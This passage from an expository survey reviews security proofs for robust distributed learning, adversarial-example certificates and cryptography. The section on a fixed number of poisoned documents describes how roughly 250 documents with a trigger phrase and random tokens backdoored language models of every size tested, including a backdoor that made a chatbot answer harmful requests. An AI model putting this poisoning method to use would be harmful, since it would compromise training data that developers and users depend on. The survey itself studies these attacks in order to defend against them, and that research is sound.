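ByzShield always did better than the DETOX grouping. In the test with nine malicious machines out of 25, it limited the corrupted share of gradients to 36 per cent and training still converged. But when six or more of 15 machines are malicious, repeating the work gives worse results than doing it once, and takes three times as much computation. ByzShield's bound also covers only the number of corrupted gradients. The server then takes a coordinate-wise median, so the method inherits all the weaknesses of that rule.

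A server could also try to restore the assumption behind DETOX by secretly drawing new groups every round. This should work if the attacker must keep the same machines, but not against the attacker in *ByzShield*, who knows every assignment and can switch machines each round.

### Poisoned data compared with arbitrary updates

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat data poisoning as more common but less harmful than model poisoning. Earlier theoretical work found that a robust method can fit the honest clients' training data about equally well under either attack. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) show that the two attacks can differ in how well the model does on new data.

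Their measure is uniform stability, the largest change in the model's loss on any example when one training example of one honest client changes. An unstable model depends too much on individual examples and may do badly on new ones. For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues studied a rule that averages the n − f updates with the smallest maximum variance. Malicious clients add instability of the order of

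data poisoning: f/(n − f)

arbitrary updates: √( f/(n − 2f) ), if f ≥ n/3

The same factor multiplies both expressions and grows with the number of training steps. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, they are 0.67 and 1.41. With 45, they are 0.82 and 2.12.

The difference arises because these attackers can see the honest clients' updates and send any value they choose, while a client with poisoned data can do neither. Suppose there are 15 clients, five of them malicious, and that five honest clients send 1 and the other five send −1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. If the attackers all send 2, the ten highest values have a variance of only 0.25, so the rule picks them and returns their average, 1.5. If one honest client's data then change slightly, the attackers can notice the change in its update and send an enormous number instead. The rule discards that number and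 the output falls to about 0, so a tiny change in one client's data has moved the output by about 1.5.

If honest gradients have a maximum size, poisoned data can't produce a larger one. The attacker must also choose the poisoned data before training starts, so the attacker can't react to what the honest clients send.

The proof of a gap covers only attackers who control at least a third of the clients. For smaller shares, Boudou and colleagues prove an upper bound for arbitrary updates but no matching lower bound. In a numerical test with 15 clients and a one-parameter model, arbitrary updates did more harm for every number of attackers from one to seven. But a third of the clients is more than 3,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, so the theorem has little relevance to federated learning on phones.

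Boudou and colleagues suggest using cryptography to limit the stronger attacker to what the weaker one can do. A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each client would commit to a dataset before training. With every update, it would prove that it had calculated the update correctly from that dataset and that the data lay within an allowed range. The −59 from the averaging example would then fail the check unless permitted data had produced it.

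This would also make backdoors harder to plant, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 50 times as many participants when they could only poison data. But the proof shows only that the client did the calculation correctly. A client can still commit to pictures of green cars labelled as birds, so the server needs a robust method as well.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of some backdoors depends on the number of poisoned examples. Limits such as 0.1 per cent assume that it depends on the malicious share instead. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

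Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

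The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German and one that made a chatbot answer harmful requests after fine-tuning. In the German test, the share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic describes the backdoors in the main experiments as simple and "designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", so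 more complex behaviour may need more poisoned documents.

A guarantee against a fixed fraction of poisoned data covers more documents as the dataset grows. For the largest model, 0.1 per cent of the text would be about 155,000 documents of this length, about 600 times as many as the attacker needed. A theorem that tolerates 0.1 per cent poisoning would therefore apply to this attack, but most such theorems don't rule out backdoors.

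A certificate based on voting would have to cover 250 poisoned documents regardless of the dataset's size, which requires more than 500 separately trained models. For the largest dataset, each model would be trained on about half a billion tokens instead of 260 billion.

Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, with no clients and no aggregation rule. In federated learning, 250 poisoned documents could all be on one phone, and the server could clip or discard that phone's update. They could also be spread over 250 phones, whose updates would look almost normal. The experiments covered neither case, so the figure of 250 can't be applied directly to federated learning. The result still makes it risky to assume that a backdoor will fade just because the honest data greatly outnumber the poisoned data.

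### Training with strangers over the internet

Some developers now train large language models on strangers' computers. These projects have much less protection than a phone keyboard with a billion users, because one malicious participant among 20 sending updates is 5 per cent of the total, and an attacker can rent the hardware instead of breaking into it.

One way to reduce the risk is to give outside contributors only work that is easy to check. In 2025, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors ran the current model to generate attempts at problems, and trusted machines computed the updates from these attempts. Contributors sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values with each attempt. A checker could recompute the fingerprint faster than the contributor had generated the text, because it could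 process all the tokens at once. This check plays a similar role to the proposed zero-knowledge proofs, but it relies on repeating the calculation instead of on cryptography. It provides evidence that the text came from the right model, but it does not limit the effect of training on that text.

Outsiders had more influence over Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters. Participants could join without permission and sent updates to the model itself. Validators scored the updates partly by testing whether they lowered the loss on samples of text. This should catch useless or crudely destructive updates, but a careful attacker could pass by training normally and adding a backdoor. Neither project's check limits the bias of the aggregate or certifies a prediction, so neither provides the kind of robustness proof that researchers have developed since 2017.

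## How security proofs have fared in other fields

Security proofs have a longer record in two other fields. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop small changes to an image from fooling a trained model, and cryptographers have been proving systems secure since the 1980s. In both fields, systems that were proved secure have still failed, usually at a point the proof did not cover.

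### Defences without proofs

To fool an image classifier, an attacker repeatedly nudges the pixel values in the direction that raises the model's loss fastest. Many early defences only made that direction hard to find. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the model classifies the image. Changing a pixel by 0.001 then almost never affects the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls, even though a change of 0.05 might still fool the model.

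Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without proofs from one conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradient. To get past a step such as rounding, they ran the defence as designed but calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing. This and similar methods defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training, which trains the model on pictures altered to mislead it, held up better, keeping 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 3 per cent of its range.

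Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as random guessing finding mistakes that the gradient attack misses. Researchers then started treating the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list doesn't cover every case.

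By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, which almost nobody had done in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an older defence without adapting it to their own, much as the first tests of centred clipping used attacks that ignored its reference point.

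One of the 13 papers contained many proofs, but Tramèr and colleagues found them mostly unrelated to the defence. The paper's model converted each picture to a point and chose the label whose fixed target point was nearest. Standard attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24 per cent, and an attack that moved the picture's point towards a wrong label's target reduced it to less than 0.5 per cent.

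### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds whatever method the attacker uses. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the label that the model gives most often. CRFL later did something similar with noise on the model's parameters. If the leading label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change to the picture shorter than

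R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations, so 97.7 per cent becomes 2 and 2.3 per cent becomes −2. If σ is 0.5 and the model labels 97.7 per cent of the copies "cat" and the rest "dog", R is 1.

The proof considers the classifier most affected by a given change to the picture. The change moves the cloud of noisy copies by the length of the change, and the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. Even this classifier labels most copies "cat" until the cloud has moved two standard deviations, which is a distance of 1 in the example. The theorem assumes nothing about the network, and no larger radius can be proved from the two probabilities alone.

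A change of length 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by eight shades out of 255. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would shift each value by less than one shade. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 37 per cent of test pictures at a radius of 1. The same model was right on 57 per cent without an attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that certification takes a lot of computation.

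Known attacks get around these certificates without refuting the theorem, either by making changes larger than R or by exploiting rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

### Large changes that look natural

A change can be long but hard to notice. Darkening every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by five shades is a change of length 7.6, far larger than any radius in the ImageNet tests.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for smooth changes of this sort that made the model give the same wrong label to nearly all the noisy copies. The system then issued a certificate for the wrong label. Each certificate was still correct, since no small change to the attacked picture would have altered that label. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attacked pictures and 0.47 for ordinary ones. On ImageNet, attacked pictures had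 smaller radii than ordinary ones at the two higher noise levels.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such certificates are widely misunderstood. As with voting, a certified label can be wrong, and the certificate doesn't show whether somebody has already altered the picture. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would earn a certificate for all of them. Cullen and colleagues also warn that published certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search. The criticism is fair, but a certificate still does what its designers intended if the attacker can't make a change longer than R, because the altered picture must then have the same label as the original.

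### Rounding errors

Proofs like these treat numbers as exact, but computers usually keep only about seven or 16 significant digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited this rounding. For a classifier with a flat boundary, a simple formula gives the exact distance from a picture to the boundary, and this distance serves as the certified radius, within which the label should not change. If the computer rounds the distance up, the radius extends slightly past the boundary, and the label can change within it. The attack moves straight towards the boundary, as far as the computed radius, and then tries thousands of neighbouring values that differ only in the last digits. In one case the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and a change of length 333.6087764918924 altered the label.

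Much of the attack's success came from rounding when measuring the length of the change. The attack worked on about half of random linear classifiers when ordinary software measured the length, but on about 5 per cent when Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on the true length instead. For linear classifiers trained on MNIST, the highest success rates were 23 per cent with ordinary software and 0.16 per cent with the upper limit. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, reduced the success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

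These violations seem harmless in practice, because an attacker who can make a change of 333.6087764918924 can presumably make a slightly larger one. But errors elsewhere can be far larger. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that subtracts a fixed number a from its input, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the original input. With a = 0.82, nearly all noisy copies of a pass the check, but only 46 per cent of noisy copies of 0 do. Smoothing certifies that the label stays the same within 1.26 of a, but the label is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

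An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, but a dishonest company could hide the trick in a model to get certificates on a known test set. Voráček and Hein also provided a fix that rounds the noisy pictures to a fixed grid and draws the noise using whole numbers. The repaired method took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture instead of 9.82, and ordinary networks kept almost the same certificates.

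Jin and colleagues reported breaking up to 21 per cent of smoothing certificates on MNIST. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and suspected it was due to luck, because the attack tries many altered images and each vote is random. Jin and colleagues' own figures support this suspicion. At the noise level where the attack succeeded most often, using 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100 cut the success rate from 21 to 5 per cent. Rounding does not explain this drop, because using more copies does not reduce it.

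Rounding can also change the output of a robust aggregation rule. Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, notes that when two clients have nearly equal MultiKrum scores, a rounding error in the last digit can decide which one the rule selects. If the rule averages five updates and the two candidates differ by 1 in some parameter, the result changes by 0.2. This should hardly affect the bound on MultiKrum's error, since both candidates score about equally well, but it matters when several machines must compute exactly the same model. Gillespie uses whole-number arithmetic to prevent such mismatches.

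### Errors and omissions in cryptographic proofs

A typical proof in cryptography shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers. Like a theorem about Byzantine clients, the proof covers every attack that its model of the attacker allows.

Some of these proofs were wrong. *Critical perspectives on provable security*, an overview by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, lists major claims whose proofs contained fallacies. The first claim concerns OAEP, a way of padding messages before encrypting them. Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof in 2001, seven years after it was published, and other researchers soon gave a different proof for OAEP's main use, with the RSA cryptosystem.

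A correct proof may also describe a simpler system than the one people use. A real device can take slightly longer, or draw more power, for some secret keys than for others, and an attacker can measure this. In a well-known example, some servers using SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, responded differently or more slowly to messages with incorrect padding, and attackers could use the difference to recover the encrypted text piece by piece. A proof that treats encryption as a function from inputs to outputs leaves out time. Similarly, the theorems on filtering covered whole updates, while the servers filtered chunks.

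### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argue in *Another look at "provable security"* that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to security and leads to misleading papers. They accept that the formal results sometimes agree with common sense. In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), they add that even elegant definitions of security fail to cover many types of attack.

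Other cryptographers replied sharply. Goldreich, in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calls their claims "utterly wrong" and accuses them of misunderstanding theoretical research. When Koblitz repeated the criticism in a mathematics magazine in 2007, Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk wrote letters to the editors, as *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) records.

The critics were right that "provably secure" suggests much more than a theorem about a model can deliver. But supporters of proofs also had a point, because a correct proof rules out every attack within the model. Anyone looking for a weakness can therefore concentrate on the assumptions and on how the real system differs from the model.

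Another complaint concerned parameter sizes. Bellovin (2007) wrote in *Neal Koblitz critiques modern cryptography* that choosing them takes detailed analysis and "not just worst-case bounds". Suppose the best method for solving a hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and a proof turns any successful attack into a solution that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long as the attack. The proof then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps. An asymptotic theorem does not show the factor of 2⁴⁰, so cryptographers increasingly state such factors and choose longer keys to make up for them. Robust aggregation could benefit from the same practice, since RandEigen's "near-optimal" bound has a factor of about 116.

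Cryptographers also test the assumptions in public. From 1991, the company RSA offered prizes for factoring specific large numbers, and the results helped users judge how long their keys had to be. Public testing can also show that an assumption is false. The security proof for SIKE, a proposed encryption method, assumed that a certain problem was hard. In 2022, after SIKE had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that the problem was easy and broke SIKE in about an hour on one processor core.

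Many cryptographic systems rely on the same few problems, so thousands of people can study those problems for decades. Proofs for aggregation rules instead rely on properties of the honest clients' data, such as low variance, which have to be checked again for every system and may change during training.

### Proofs checked by computer

A proof checker such as Rocq or Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. It would probably have rejected the flawed 2019 proof for MultiKrum, but it could not have shown that ordinary training is too noisy to satisfy Krum's variance condition.

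A proof checker also can't verify that a theorem states the intended property. *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) recalls a researcher who wanted to prove a formula that he believed meant his operating system had no leaks. The formula was true of every function, so a checker would have accepted a proof that established nothing about his system.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that already had a computer-checked proof of correctness. The certifier calculates how fast the gap between the leading label's score and any other can shrink as the picture changes. If the gap is 2 and shrinks by at most 5 per unit of distance, a change of length 0.3 can shrink it by at most 1.5, which isn't enough to close it. The certifier does its own calculations exactly, but its proof assumes that the network also calculates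 exactly.

On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none for ordinary test pictures at the standard radii. An attacker who controls the network's parameters can do much more damage. Near one million, a 32-bit floating-point number can change only in steps of 1/16, so adding 0.03 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0. Murray added a million to every value in the network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the next step. This would have made almost no difference with exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold.

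The altered MNIST model was still 98.3 per cent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at a radius of 0.3. Murray's search found that 24 of these certificates were false. The same trick produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 per cent of those issued for CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts because the search could have missed some.

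Murray then developed a certifier that also accounts for rounding error. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and on most of the networks it rejected few valid ones. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to help develop the theory and its Rocq proofs, and personally checked the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. The certifier that runs is a separate Python program that has not been verified in Rocq, so a bug could still produce a false certificate.

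### Searching for attacks by computer

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a program that automates part of the work. It searches for the combination of parts from known attacks that works best against a given defence. In tests on 24 defences, it found between 3 and 51 per cent more successful alterations than the leading standard attack for ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest.

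A program of this kind can only combine parts that its designers supply. General-purpose AI systems can also read a defence's code and write new attack code, which makes it easier to test a defence against attacks designed for it. In Murray's work, AI helped develop parts of the search for false certificates as well as the proofs. The search ran the networks in ordinary computer arithmetic, so it could show that the original proof's assumption of exact arithmetic mattered, which rechecking the proof could not have done.
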